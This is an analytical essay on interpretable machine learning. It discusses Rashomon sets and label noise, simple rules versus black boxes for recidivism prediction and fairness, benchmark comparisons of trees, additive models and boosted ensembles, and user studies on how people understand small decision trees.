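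In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) proved that reversing labels at random increases the variance of a model's errors, provided the model does better than guessing. (Counting an error as 1 and a correct answer as 0, the variance is the error rate times one minus the error rate.) The last column of the table illustrates this theorem. Higher variance makes accuracy harder to measure. In a test group of 692 people, the typical chance error in the simple rule's measured accuracy rises from 1.1 points with no noise to 1.8 points with 30% noise, while its real disadvantage falls from ten points to four. More data would reduce the chance error, but with 30% noise the real disadvantage would still be four points.

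### From noise to a simple model

Rudin's group describes this abundance of nearly equivalent models with the Rashomon set. For a given training set and family of models, it contains every model f that satisfies

training error of f ≤ lowest training error in the family + θ

where θ is the loss of accuracy that the user will accept. If the best tree is wrong on 33% of the training cases and θ is 0.01, the Rashomon set contains every tree that is wrong on at most 34%. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the whole family that belongs to the set. In the table above, with θ at 0.04, the simple rule is outside the set when the labels are correct and joins it when chance reverses 30% of them.

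Semenova and colleagues argue that noise leads to simple models in four steps:

1. Noise increases the variance of the models' errors.
2. Higher variance widens the gap between training and test accuracy.
3. The analyst notices this gap in cross-validation and switches to a simpler family, such as shallower trees.
4. A larger share of the simpler family is near-best, which makes it more likely that an even simpler model will also do well.

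Their experiments support several of these steps. When they added noise to four data sets, cross-validation chose shallower CART trees. On 12 data sets, adding noise also increased the average number of near-best trees of depth four. They acknowledge that the link between noise and larger Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments like these rather than on tight theoretical bounds.

They did prove the fourth step for full trees with yes-or-no features, but under strong assumptions. Some of the features must be too weak to produce a near-best tree by themselves. The number of features must also be below 2^(2^d) for trees of depth d, a limit that the Broward data, with 13 features, meet at depth two or more. The hardest condition to meet is that every leaf of every near-best tree must classify at least θn more training cases correctly than incorrectly, where n is the number of training cases.

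With 6,907 people and θ at 0.01, each leaf needs a surplus of at least 70 correct predictions over incorrect ones. A tree that is 67% accurate has a total surplus of (0.67 − 0.33) × 6,907, or about 2,350, which is enough for 33 leaves. A full tree of depth five has 32 leaves, so it could meet the condition only if the surplus were spread almost evenly. A full tree of depth six has 64 leaves and would have to be more than 82% accurate, and no model has come close to that accuracy on these data. Semenova and colleagues say their assumptions usually hold in practice, but noise shrinks the surplus and makes this one harder to satisfy, while a smaller θ would make it easier. Their conclusion may still be right where the proof doesn't apply, since they also calculated the Rashomon ratio directly on 14 data sets and found that it fell as depth increased from one to seven.

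### Whether a simple model is likely to be among the best

Having many near-best models makes it more likely, but not certain, that at least one is simple. *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) illustrates this with a lottery. Suppose a family has 100,000 models, 1% of them are near-best, and the simple models are a random sample of 526. The chance that none of the 526 is near-best is about 0.99⁵²⁶, or 0.5%, so at least one simple model is almost certainly near-best.

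The 1% figure is far too high for trees. Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, cite estimates that even large Rashomon sets, which allow five extra percentage points of error, make up only about 10⁻³⁷% of all models in the family. At that rate, a random sample would need about 5 × 10³⁹ simple models to have a 99% chance of including a near-best one, far more than the roughly 27 million full trees of depth three that are possible with 13 yes-or-no features.

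If simple models were a random sample, a short rule as good as the one for Broward County would be almost impossible. Simple models must have some systematic advantage, and the obvious one is that people record features such as age and convictions because they are informative. Semenova, Rudin and Parr recognised that random sampling was an artificial assumption and also proved a version of their result without it. This version requires that small changes in a model cause only small changes in its loss, and that every near-best complex model has a simple model close to it. The result depends mostly on the second requirement, which nearly assumes the conclusion. They note that conditions like these are usually hard to verify.

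Rudin's reply to Breiman depends on similar conditions, so the strongest evidence for Broward County is the direct comparison, in which the simple rule was as accurate as the forest.

### Listing all the near-best trees

Analysts can find out whether good small trees exist by using programs that list them. An earlier program, TreeFARMS, could list them exactly for some data sets but often ran out of memory. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) presents a method that produces the trees in order, starting with the best, so a user can stop at any point.

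Heile and colleagues' program, PRAXIS, is faster but approximate. For each possible split, it quickly grows a good tree on each side and adds up their losses. It discards the split if the total exceeds the limit for a near-best tree, and otherwise explores it further. It can miss a near-best tree when the quick trees are too far from optimal. On a version of the COMPAS data with 4,966 people and 44 yes-or-no features, PRAXIS took 0.09 seconds to list the trees of depth five or less whose loss was within 3% of the lowest. SORTeD took 7 seconds and TreeFARMS took 65. PRAXIS found every near-best tree in repeated tests on these data, and at least 98% on average on each of the other data sets where the group could check.

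A court could go through such a list and choose a tree that avoids a disputed feature or treats two groups more equally. But models that are about equally accurate can make different predictions for the same person. For example, a 24-year-old with two convictions gets "no new charge" from the CORELS list shown above and "new charge" from the variant with the extra rule, and accuracy gives no reason to prefer either prediction. Similarly, COMPAS and the pooled judgments in Dressel and Farid's study had nearly the same overall accuracy but agreed on only 69.2% of defendants. A published rule at least lets the defendant see that the outcome depended on a choice between age bands.

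### Fairness and the meaning of a new charge

Equal accuracy doesn't make a rule fair. *Algorithmic fairness* recounts ProPublica's finding that, among people who faced no new charges, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled higher risk. The CORELS lists showed a similar pattern, although none used race, even when it was available. Black defendants in the data were younger on average and had more past crimes (4.4 compared with 2.6), so rules based on youth and convictions apply to more of them.

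Holsinger and colleagues argue that such differences are mathematically unavoidable if a score is equally reliable for both groups and the groups have different rearrest rates. Suppose 50 of 100 people in one group and 30 of 100 in another will face new charges. In each group, a rule identifies 60% of those people, and 60% of its "yes" predictions are correct.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
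| People who will face a new charge | 50 | 30 |
| Correct "yes" predictions | 30 | 18 |
| Wrong "yes" predictions | 20 | 12 |
| Share of the others wrongly predicted "yes" | 20 of 50 (40%) | 12 of 70 (17%) |

The rule is equally reliable in both groups by one standard but much harsher on group A by another. Angelino and colleagues reply that a transparent rule makes it much easier to debate which standard is right, though it doesn't settle the question. Anyone can see that the cut-off at three convictions contributes to the difference and work out the effect of moving it.

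A deeper problem is that new charges are an imperfect measure of new crimes. Popular Science's *Courts use algorithms to help determine sentencing* points out that two people can commit the same crime and have different chances of arrest. If half of each group reoffends but police catch 80% of offenders in one group and 50% in the other, the recorded rates are 40% and 25%. A model trained on those records will rate the first group as riskier, and its test accuracy won't reveal the mistake because the test labels have the same bias. The noise argument doesn't solve this, since all the near-best models fit the same biased labels. Prior convictions may have the same bias.

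Models with similar accuracy at a single cut-off can also differ in ways that matter to a court. In two other data sets, Lin and colleagues gave a logistic regression ten more facts about each person, covering subjects such as employment and drug use. Its accuracy hardly changed, because "no" remained the best prediction for nearly everyone, but it became better at ranking people by risk. In one of these data sets, the half it ranked as riskiest contained 80% of the people who later returned to prison. A list that only predicts "yes" or "no" can't rank people within either group, so a probation service with a fixed number of places might lose more by using it than the accuracy figures suggest.

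The Broward result is also only one case, and a favourable one for simple rules. CORELS did about as well as more complex methods at predicting whether New York police would find a weapon on someone they stopped. But this too is a noisy problem about human behaviour, so it gives little evidence of how well simple rules would do on tasks with clear-cut answers, such as letter recognition.

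## What transparency costs across large collections of data sets

The rule list for Broward County matched far more complex models, but one data set can't show how often that happens. Several groups have therefore compared the accuracy of transparent models and black boxes on dozens or hundreds of data sets.

### Ninety data sets and a limit of seven

In *The non-linear nature of the cost of comprehensibility*, Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2022) used all 90 two-class data sets in the Penn Machine Learning Benchmark, a public collection of real and simulated data. They trained models on 75% of each data set and tested them on the other 25%.

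The transparent models were decision trees, sets of if-then rules and logistic regressions. Each could have at most seven elements, meaning leaves in a tree, rules in a rule set or coefficients in a regression. The limit of seven comes from a 1956 paper by the psychologist George Miller on short-term memory. The black boxes were random forests, neural networks with one hidden layer, and support vector machines, which can draw curved boundaries between classes. Trees, rule sets and regressions with more than 50 elements also counted as black boxes.

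The main results use the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of a model's "yes" predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of the true "yes" cases that the model finds.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose 10 of 100 borrowers will default. A model flags eight borrowers, six of whom default, so its precision is 6/8, its recall is 6/10 and its F1 score is 0.67. Its accuracy is 94%. A model that flags nobody would have an accuracy of 90% but an F1 score of 0.

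Goethals and colleagues define the cost of comprehensibility as

(F1 of the best black box − F1 of the best transparent model) / (the higher of the two)

If the best black box scores 0.80 and the best transparent model scores 0.76, the cost is 5%.

The best black box won on 62 of the 90 data sets (68.89%). The difference in score was small on most data sets, but the black box did much better on a few, and the transparent model did much better on a few others. Such large gaps are less surprising with F1 than with accuracy, because a model's F1 score can fall to 0 when it misses every case of a rare class. The collection also includes simulated data, and a simulated checkerboard could produce a much larger gap than most real tables do.

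The limit of seven elements makes the cost of transparency look higher than it would for a reader willing to work through a larger model. Goethals and colleagues left out models with 8 to 50 elements because their transparency depends on the reader and the application, as Goethals (2024) explains in *Explaining prediction models to address ethical issues in business and society*, a thesis that reprints the study. But a tree with 20 leaves may be readable enough for many purposes. In the comparison by van der Linden and colleagues, optimal trees of depth five, which have at most 32 leaves, were nearly as accurate as much larger CART trees. Some of the cost that Goethals and colleagues measured therefore probably comes from stopping at seven leaves. In principle, the best-performing black box on a data set could even have been a single large tree.

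### Six black boxes against three transparent models

Goethals and colleagues picked the best model in each group by its score on the test set, then compared the two winners on the same test set. This favours the larger group, and each data set had up to six black boxes but only three transparent models. If all nine were equally good and made independent errors, the top scorer would be a black box two times in three, close to the 69% they found.

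Goethals acknowledges that this method adds some bias and reports a check in which the researchers chose the models by cross-validation on the training data. The black box still performed better on 68.89% of the data sets (62 of 90). This check tests only one model from each group, so two equally good groups would each perform better about half the time. If the data sets were also independent, the chance of the black box performing better on 62 or more would be about 1 in 4,000. The black boxes' advantage is therefore real, although the original method may have exaggerated its size on small data sets.

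The comparison also favored the transparent models by leaving boosted trees out of the black boxes. Boosted trees did better than random forests in Grinsztajn and colleagues' benchmark.

The result is also weak evidence about trees in particular, because the best transparent model could be a logistic regression. Suppose the classes meet along the diagonal of the unit square. A logistic regression with two features can separate them perfectly, so the measured loss of accuracy from requiring a transparent model would be zero. A tree with seven leaves would misclassify at least 1/14 of the square, or about 7%, but the study's measure would not include that error.

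### Training a small model on a black box's predictions

Goethals and colleagues also tested whether a black box can help build a better transparent model. They replaced the training labels with the predictions of the best black box and trained small surrogate models on the relabelled data. The surrogates could be trees, rule sets, logistic regressions or two other kinds of model designed for this purpose.

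Training a tree on a black box's predictions instead of the original outcomes can help because a good black box filters out some of the noise. Suppose that 70% of applicants with savings above a threshold repay their loans, compared with 30% of those below it, and that the two groups are equally large. Splitting the original data at the threshold lowers the Gini impurity from 0.50 to 0.42. If a black box has learned the pattern, it predicts "repay" for everyone above the threshold and "default" for everyone below it. Splitting those predictions at the same threshold lowers the impurity from 0.50 to 0. The useful split is then much easier to distinguish from splits that look good by chance, so a tree with only seven leaves is less likely to waste a leaf on a chance pattern.

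On average, the surrogates scored slightly higher than transparent models trained on the original labels, and the difference was statistically significant. It was clearest on the 62 data sets where a black-box model had scored best, and was not significant on the other 28.

Two features of the method probably inflate the benefit. Goethals and colleagues again picked the best model in each group on the test set, but the surrogates came from five kinds of model and the ordinary transparent models from only three. The 62 data sets also include some where the ordinary transparent model scored poorly on the test set by chance, and a second transparent model would tend to do better on those even if the black box's predictions didn't help.

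Rudin's objection to surrogates doesn't apply to this use, because the small model makes the decisions itself. It may still be less accurate than the black box, and on a few data sets the gap in accuracy remained large.

### Which data sets had large gaps

A user would like to know in advance whether a data set is one of the few with a large gap between the black box and the transparent model. Goethals and colleagues calculated many standard properties of each data set and used regression to see which were related to the gap. The table shows the five properties that were significant for F1. The last column comes from a second version of the regression, which apparently uses accuracy. A positive number means the gap was larger when the property was higher.

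| Property of the data set | F1 | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Number of features needed to determine the class | −0.72 | −0.17 |
| Irrelevant information in the features | −0.72 | −0.17 |
| Error rate when each case copies the class of its nearest neighbour | −0.23 | not significant |
| Difficulty of separating most cases with a flat boundary | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Distance from being separable by a flat boundary | 0.12 | 0.08 |

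The last two rows make sense because a black box can fit a more flexible boundary than logistic regression, which helps only when a flat boundary doesn't separate the classes well.

The first two rows have the same coefficients and significance levels as each other in each version. Both properties are high when the average feature reveals little about the class, so they should probably count as one finding. According to Goethals and colleagues, high values of these properties lower the scores of both groups but lower those of the black boxes more, perhaps because a flexible model also fits irrelevant patterns. This agrees with the argument that noise shrinks the gap between simple and complex models. But the effect is much weaker and barely significant in the second version, so the size of the first result may depend on how F1 behaves on difficult data.

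The group recommends trying a black box if a small gain in accuracy is worth the loss of transparency, "the level of noise is high" and the data require a complex model. The regression supports the condition about complexity but contradicts the one about noise, since noisier data had smaller gaps. The advice would fit the results if it required low noise instead.

A significant coefficient also doesn't guarantee a useful prediction for a new data set. With 90 data sets and many properties to test, some relationships will appear by chance. The safer part of the advice is to start with a transparent model and use it as a benchmark. On ordinary tables, training one model of each kind and comparing them usually takes less effort than predicting from the data's properties which will perform better.

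### How an explainable boosting machine works

How much accuracy a person gives up for transparency depends on which transparent model they choose. Mattia Billa and colleagues compared several in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*. They used the same benchmark collection as Goethals and colleagues but removed the simulated data, leaving 79 two-class data sets and 137 regression data sets, where the task is to predict a number. They tested seven methods for classification and nine for regression.

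The best performer overall was the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which adds up one learned curve per feature and, optionally, a few terms for pairs of features:

score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d) + (terms for selected pairs)

Here b is a starting value and each f is a curve that the program learns from the data. Suppose a bank's EBM starts everyone at 0.5. An applicant gets −0.4 for being 24, +0.3 for a balance of 14,000 and +0.6 for having no existing loan, for a total of 1.0. The standard logistic formula, 1/(1 + e^−1.0), converts this total into a 73% chance of approval. A chart for each feature shows how many points each value adds or subtracts.

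An EBM learns its curves from small trees:

1. Give every case the same starting score.
2. Take the first feature, grow a very small tree that tests only that feature to predict the remaining errors, and add a small fraction of its output to the scores.
3. Do the same for each of the other features in turn.
4. Repeat the whole cycle many times.
5. Add together all the trees that test the same feature. Their sum is that feature's curve.

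With 20 features and 200 cycles, this procedure grows 4,000 trees, but they can be combined into 20 charts, one for each feature. The trees in a random forest can't be combined this way because each one mixes many features. An EBM is therefore an ensemble of axis-aligned trees that can still be read part by part. Like a sum of one-test trees, it can easily follow a slanted boundary, but a checkerboard needs a term for the pair of features, which the program can display as a coloured map.

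Working out a prediction by hand requires a value from every chart, so an EBM with many features is decomposable but hardly simulatable.

### Predicting numbers

For the regression data sets, Billa and colleagues measured accuracy with R², which is 1 minus the ratio of a model's total squared error to the total squared error of always predicting the average. A perfect model scores 1, and always predicting the average scores 0.

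EBMs ranked significantly above every other method. The second group consisted of symbolic regression, which searches for a short mathematical formula, a neural network that also adds up one curve per feature, and a regression with powers and products of the features. Single trees were in the last group, along with nearest-neighbour prediction and ordinary linear models. (A direct comparison of the scores, rather than the ranks, found no significant difference between EBMs and symbolic regression.)

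Trees did relatively well where the relationships were curved and relatively badly where they were close to linear, a weakness that Tan and colleagues' theory predicts.

The limit on depth made this weakness more serious. To keep the trees readable, Billa and colleagues capped depth at six, or at half the number of features plus one if that was lower. For a table with four features, the maximum was three. If the outcome is the sum of four independent features, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best tree of depth three splits three of them in half and ignores the fourth. Halving a feature's range removes three-quarters of its variance, and the tree does this for three-quarters of the features, so its R² is at most 3/4 × 3/4 ≈ 0.56. A linear regression would score 1, and an EBM could come close.

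Trees also fell in the ranking when the test cases differed from the training cases. In one experiment, Billa and colleagues removed a quarter of the range of outcomes from the training data and tested the models on that quarter. EBMs remained among the top methods. If the missing quarter is the top one, a tree can't predict those outcomes correctly, because each leaf predicts an average of training outcomes, which can't exceed the highest of them. An EBM can predict a higher value by adding several favourable effects together, such as those of a large house and a good location.

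When a regression user replaces a black box with a small tree, the loss in accuracy has two parts. The first is the gap between the black box and the best transparent model, and the second is the gap between that model and the tree. The second gap was substantial in these results.

### Predicting classes

The methods' scores were much closer together in classification. EBMs had slightly higher F1 scores, and naive Bayes did poorly. The other five methods, which included single greedy trees, GOSDT's optimal trees and logistic regression, had heavily overlapping scores and no stable order. Choosing a tree over most other transparent models therefore made little difference to the score on average.

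The difference between the two kinds of task is plausible, because cases in the same leaf of a classification tree can have very different probabilities, and the leaf will still predict the likelier class for each of them if those probabilities are all on the same side of 50%.

Billa and colleagues also tried to predict which method would perform best on each data set. They trained a random forest to predict the difference in score between every pair of methods from the data sets' properties, including size, number of features and overlap between the classes, and tested it on data sets not used in training. Its predictions for regression were consistently better than assuming the average difference, except for pairs of very similar methods, but its predictions for classification rarely were. Dividing the classification data sets into halves by each property didn't reveal a clear order among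 the methods either.

The one exception was data sets in which a single feature separated the classes well. On these, logistic regression rose in the ranking and ordinary trees fell. This is surprising, because a tree needs only one split to use such a feature. Perhaps every method learns the strong feature easily, so the ranking depends on many weaker effects, which logistic regression can add together but a short tree cannot.

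These results don't contradict the regression by Goethals and colleagues, which was about how far transparent models fall behind black boxes. Billa and colleagues studied only transparent models and asked which would do best. Their test was also stricter, because a property had to help predict results on new data sets.

### Smaller trees with slightly lower scores

GOSDT's trees were much smaller than the greedy trees, but they scored slightly lower and took about 100 times as long to train. This appears to conflict with van der Linden and colleagues' finding that optimal trees are more accurate than greedy trees of the same depth.

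The settings explain at least part of the difference. Billa and colleagues set GOSDT's penalty per leaf between 0.01 and 0.2, so each extra leaf had to prevent errors on more than 1% of the training cases. The greedy trees had no such penalty, only a minimum number of cases per leaf. GOSDT also minimized errors plus penalties, but Billa and colleagues scored it by F1, which can be low even for a tree with few errors when one class is rare.

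Suppose 30 of 1,000 borrowers default. A tree that predicts "repay" for everyone makes 30 errors. Adding a leaf that picks out 15 borrowers, of whom 12 default, would reduce the errors to 21. But a penalty of 0.01 per leaf is equivalent to ten errors, and this leaf removes only nine, so GOSDT keeps the tree that finds no defaults and has an F1 score of 0. A greedy tree could add the leaf and score 0.53. The results fit this explanation, since GOSDT's scores were unusually sensitive to how unequal the classes were.

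GOSDT also searched fewer trees than its guarantee of optimality may suggest. To save time, this version first grew a set of boosted trees and used them to guide the search, including which thresholds to try for numeric features. The resulting tree can be optimal among those searched and still miss a better threshold.

Billa and colleagues limited the final training run to five minutes. A few more minutes of training hardly matter for a model that a bank will use for years, but they matter more when someone has to retrain a model often or try many settings. Choosing those settings well can matter more for accuracy than proving that the tree is optimal.

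### Single trees against boosted trees

*XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) directly compares single trees with boosted trees. It tests several methods on seven data sets and reports macro F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for each class. The boosted trees were built with XGBoost, a widely used program.

| Data set | Cases | Single tree | Logistic regression | Boosted trees | Boosted trees' lead over the single tree |
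|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Churn (bank customers who leave) | 10,000 | 0.735 | 0.601 | 0.750 | 0.015 |
| Adult income | 48,842 | 0.787 | 0.782 | 0.815 | 0.028 |
| Spam e-mail | 4,601 | 0.915 | 0.921 | 0.957 | 0.042 |
| Car ratings | 1,728 | 0.932 | 0.358 | 0.974 | 0.042 |
| German credit | 1,000 | 0.645 | 0.701 | 0.716 | 0.071 |
| Forest cover | 581,012 | 0.844 | 0.476 | 0.942 | 0.098 |
| Gesture phases | 9,873 | 0.448 | 0.224 | 0.638 | 0.190 |

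The boosted trees scored higher on all seven data sets. Their median lead was 0.042, and two large gaps raised the average to 0.069. Goethals and colleagues found the same uneven pattern on 90 data sets. The smallest gap, on the churn data, could easily be due to chance, since scores varied by up to 0.032 between test groups.

German credit is another case in which a tree gave up more performance than transparency required. The tree scored 0.071 below the boosted trees, but logistic regression scored only 0.015 below them and beat a random forest, which scored 0.657. Oblique splits had already produced a large gain on the same data in the tests by Zharmagambetov and colleagues, so a weighted sum of several features seems to suit this problem. On four other data sets, logistic regression was much worse than the tree, so no one kind of transparent model was the best choice throughout.

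The gesture data have 32 numeric features describing a person's movements. Such data are closer to sensor signals than to business records, and a useful pattern may depend on how several measurements combine. A single tree has difficulty with that kind of pattern, as it does with any slanted boundary.

These gaps probably understate how much accuracy is lost by using a readable tree. Elhadri and colleagues tried depth limits of 5, 10, 15 and 20, with no limit on the number of leaves. Even the lowest limit allows 32 leaves, and a limit of 20 allows more than a million if there are enough cases. In tests by van der Linden and colleagues, CART performed best on similar forest data only with very large trees, so a tree of depth three would probably score well below 0.844. The table mainly measures how much better many trees perform than a single tree whose size is barely restricted.

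A single tree can occasionally beat an ensemble. The trees in this comparison scored higher than random forests on the car data (0.932 to 0.908) and slightly higher on forest cover. Elhadri and colleagues limited the forests to the same depths and to at most 300 trees, so other settings might have reversed this result.

### A neural network with labelled parts

Elhadri and colleagues introduced XNNTab, a neural network they describe as fully interpretable. Its score was within 0.02 of the boosted trees' on six of the seven data sets, all except forest cover. If their description is right, transparency lowered the score little, if at all, on those six.

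XNNTab first trains an ordinary neural network. A second network then breaks up the first one's internal signals into a larger set of signals, most of which are zero for any given case. A separate program looks for a short rule describing the cases that activate each signal, such as "aged 20 or under and working at most 24 hours a week". The final prediction is a weighted sum of the signals.

The spam model is fairly easy to inspect, with an average of 3.3 active signals per prediction. The Adult income model has about 29 and the forest model 115, so checking one prediction by hand means going through a long list of rules. The rules also only approximate the signals. In the Adult model, one rule covers 76% of the cases that strongly activate its signal, while another covers just 24%. The network uses the signal, not the rule, so Rudin's objection to surrogates applies to these rules. Elhadri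 and colleagues acknowledge that they add the rules after training and can't find one for every signal.

A comparison of accuracy therefore depends heavily on what counts as transparent. If a weighted sum of 115 partly labelled signals qualifies, the loss of accuracy is small. If a person has to be able to follow the whole calculation, XNNTab is a black box, and the accuracy gap between the single trees and the boosted trees is more relevant.

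### Additive models against black boxes

The evidence that transparency can come with little loss of accuracy is strongest for additive models such as EBMs. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) compared seven additive models with seven other methods on 20 data sets, ten for classification and ten for regression. The other methods included single trees, linear or logistic regression, random forests and two leading programs for boosted trees. The study took 68,500 model runs, including a thorough search for the best settings.

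Kruschel and colleagues concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between accuracy and interpretability for tabular data. This means only that a highly accurate model need not be a black box; a black box can still be more accurate on a particular data set. Like Goethals and colleagues and Elhadri and colleagues, they tested no tabular foundation models, which now lead the main benchmarks. The accuracy gap between a transparent model and the best available black box has probably grown since these studies.

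The project also rated how readable the models were, using six criteria that included whether a model is additive, linear and smooth. Single trees rated poorly, which Billa and colleagues call counter-intuitive. A tree has abrupt steps and does not add up separate effects, so it scores poorly on these criteria however short it is. An additive model with 50 curves would satisfy most of the criteria. The ratings are useful for comparing additive models with one another, but poor for comparing them with trees.

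*Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2025) reviews 143 papers with 430 data sets and similarly finds that neither additive models nor neural networks are consistently more accurate. The networks tended to do better with more data and more features, but this advantage shrank over time. Because the results come from many separate papers, they reflect how people use the methods in practice, as well as differences in skill and effort. For example, a researcher may spend much longer tuning one kind of model than the other.

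*Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) builds an additive model from flexible curves for single features and surfaces for pairs of features. It tests the model on a larger benchmark of 300 data sets, with the same rules for all methods. The model ranked in the top third of about 30 methods, which included leading programs for boosted trees and several modern neural networks.

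To reach that accuracy, the model needed many more parts than an EBM usually has. It uses every pair of features, whereas Billa and colleagues allowed their EBMs at most two pairs. With 20 features, it has 20 curves and 190 surfaces. A version without pairs was less accurate on the data sets that Dimitriadis and colleagues tried. Readers can still plot each part, but few people would study 210 plots, so the model's accuracy comes partly at the expense of some of the transparency that makes additive models attractive.

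The additive model's smooth curves also helped it predict in regions without training data. Dimitriadis and colleagues took 40 regression data sets, removed a connected region of cases from the middle of each, and tested the models on the missing region. The additive model lost significantly less accuracy than LightGBM, another leading program for boosted trees. A tree has no cases to guide splits inside an empty region, so its predictions there come from the leaves that extend into it from the sides. A smooth curve continues across the gap. If house prices rise steadily with floor area and the training data contain no houses between 120 and 160 square metres, the curve will predict a gradual rise over that range, while a tree will predict one or more flat steps.

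## Whether people understand small trees better

Giving up accuracy for a small tree makes sense only if people understand the tree better than the alternative. According to *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018), researchers rarely studied interpretability directly because they tended to equate it with using trees or rules. Experiments with readers have had mixed results.

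### Four models for schools and tax assessors

In *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues tested how well people understood models for two public-policy problems. They recruited participants online from related fields in the United States.

| | Education | Housing |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 1,044 records of Portuguese students | 21,613 records of homes in King County, Washington |
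| Prediction | Will the student fail the final year? | Is the home worth at least $645,000? |
| Purpose | Tutoring for up to 25% of students | Tax inspections of up to 25% of homes |
| Participants | 168 people working in schools | 168 people working in property rental |
| Accuracy of the tree | 82% | 86% |
| Accuracy of linear regression | 87% | 87% |
| Accuracy of the random forest | 87% | 89% |

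There were four versions of each system: a tree with its diagram, a linear regression with its formula, a forest with a SHAP chart for the case in question, and a forest with no such chart. With every version, participants also saw how important each feature was to the model overall. Each participant used one transparent model and one black box, in random order, and did three things with each:

1. Look at a student or home and predict the model's output.
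2. Look at another case, together with the model's output, and name the feature that mattered most to the model overall.
3. Rate eight statements, five about understanding the system and three about finding it confusing.

Participants did not do significantly better with the transparent models on either of the first two tasks. In the education study, they named the most important feature correctly 86% of the time with transparent models and 92% with black boxes. A rough 95% interval for that difference runs from about zero to 13 points in favour of the black boxes, so an advantage for transparent models on this task is unlikely.

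Participants in both of Bell and colleagues' studies found the transparent models significantly more confusing than the black boxes, although the researchers summarise their results as showing no difference in explainability. They suspect the confusion came from information overload, since the forest without SHAP gave participants the least to read. Participants reported being confused about a third of the time. In the education study, confused participants predicted outputs less well, except when they used the forest without SHAP.

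### Trees and linear regression gave different results

These averages combine trees with linear regression, and trees did better on the first task than the averages suggest. In the housing study, people predicted the tree's output significantly better than that of the linear regression or the forest without SHAP. They predicted the output of the forest with SHAP slightly better than the tree's, but the difference was not significant. In the education study, none of the other three versions differed significantly from the tree.

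The ratings for trees were also mixed. School staff said they understood the tree better than the linear regression or the forest with SHAP, while property workers rated the forest with SHAP above the tree.

Trees did worst on the second task. In the housing study, 85% of the people who saw the linear regression chose the home's grade as the most important feature, as did 85% of those who saw the forest with SHAP. Of the 76 people who saw the tree, 30 chose living area, 24 the size above ground, 20 the grade and two the view, so at most 39% of them were right, whichever feature was correct. Bell and colleagues found that people often chose the feature at the root or one near the bottom of the diagram, even though the instructions had explained feature importance.

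Choosing the root is an understandable mistake. A common measure of importance adds up how much each feature's splits reduce impurity. On the two-by-two checkerboard, the first split, on x₁, does not reduce impurity, and the later splits on x₂ remove all of it, so x₁ would get an importance of zero even though the tree cannot work without it. The task therefore tested people's knowledge of a statistic about the model more than their ability to follow its decisions. People also saw only a single case but were asked about the whole model, and Bell and colleagues acknowledge that this confused some of them.

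The first task is closer to Lipton's idea of simulating a model, but each participant predicted only one output per model, and the study used only four cases. People can also predict an output without following the model. If they know that first-year grades matter most, they can guess that a student with very low grades will fail, whichever model makes the prediction.

In the education study, 58% of the students in the quarter that the tree ranked as most likely to fail did fail, compared with 70% for the forest or the linear regression. If 100 tutoring places were assigned using the tree, about 12 fewer would go to students who were going to fail than with either of the other models.

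### The same rules as a table

Other experiments compared ways of presenting a transparent model. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) tested decision tables, trees, ordinary rules and oblique rules. According to *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2016), the participants were business students who had never used any of these formats. They classified cases, checked whether a model agreed with a statement, and judged whether two models were equivalent. The researchers recorded the students' accuracy, speed and confidence.

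The results favoured decision tables in which every case matches exactly one row. The loan tree at the start can take this form:

| Existing loan? | Balance at least 10,354.5? | Older than 26.5? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | any | any | deny |
| no | no | any | deny |
| no | yes | no | deny |
| no | yes | yes | approve |

The table makes the same prediction as the tree for every applicant, so a bank could switch to it without losing accuracy. A tree that readers find hard to use may only need a different layout.

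### What makes one tree harder than another

Piltaver and colleagues studied only decision trees. They wrote 98 questions about trees that sort animals into classes such as mammals and insects. The trees had three to 11 leaves, and each test within a tree had two to four possible answers. Sixty-nine people took part and 52 finished: 26 students, 19 data-mining experts and seven other computing specialists.

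| Task | Average time | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Classify an animal | 17.8 seconds | 97.6% |
| Say which features would have to change for the animal to land in another class | 27.3 seconds | 87.7% |
| Check whether the tree agrees with a statement | 15.9 seconds | 96.0% |
| Find an unusual property within a class, such as a bird that doesn't fly | 25.9 seconds | 72.8% |

The strongest influence was how far down the tree a person had to look for the answer. In the classification task, looking deeper took significantly longer in 13 of 18 comparisons and felt significantly harder in 16, but it didn't make people less accurate. The total number of leaves mattered less when the answer was near the root. This supports Lipton's distinction between following one path and taking in a whole tree.

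When people rated whole trees, the number of leaves mattered most. Its correlation with the average difficulty rating was 0.97, compared with 0.57 for depth and 0.17 for the number of branches at each test. A correlation of 1 would mean that the ratings rose exactly in line with the number of leaves. More than 90% of the participants found a tree with four leaves easier than one with ten. But when two trees had nine leaves each, a depth of two or four made almost no difference on average. A limit on leaves may therefore control readability better than the depth limits used in many of the accuracy comparisons.

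Presentation affected participants' preferences about as much as tree size did. On a scale from −3 to 3, they preferred the four-leaf tree to the ten-leaf one by 1.92 points, and a coloured diagram to a plain-text version of the same tree by 2.31. They preferred real feature and class names to meaningless ones by 1.54 points.

These results come from people with a background in computing, and experience made a large difference even among them. Experts found the unusual property 89% of the time and students 64%. Piltaver and colleagues also warn against applying the results to much larger trees. An optimal tree of depth five can have 32 leaves, almost three times as many as the largest tree they tested.

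### Counting leaves when the splits are oblique

Developers of oblique trees often use the number of leaves as evidence of simplicity. On data about concrete, for example, *Hinge Regression Tree* (2026) reports an average of 5.8 leaves for its oblique tree and 113 for CART's. The correlation of 0.97 doesn't justify that use, because Piltaver and colleagues tested trees whose questions, unlike oblique tests, need no arithmetic (for example, whether an animal has a backbone).

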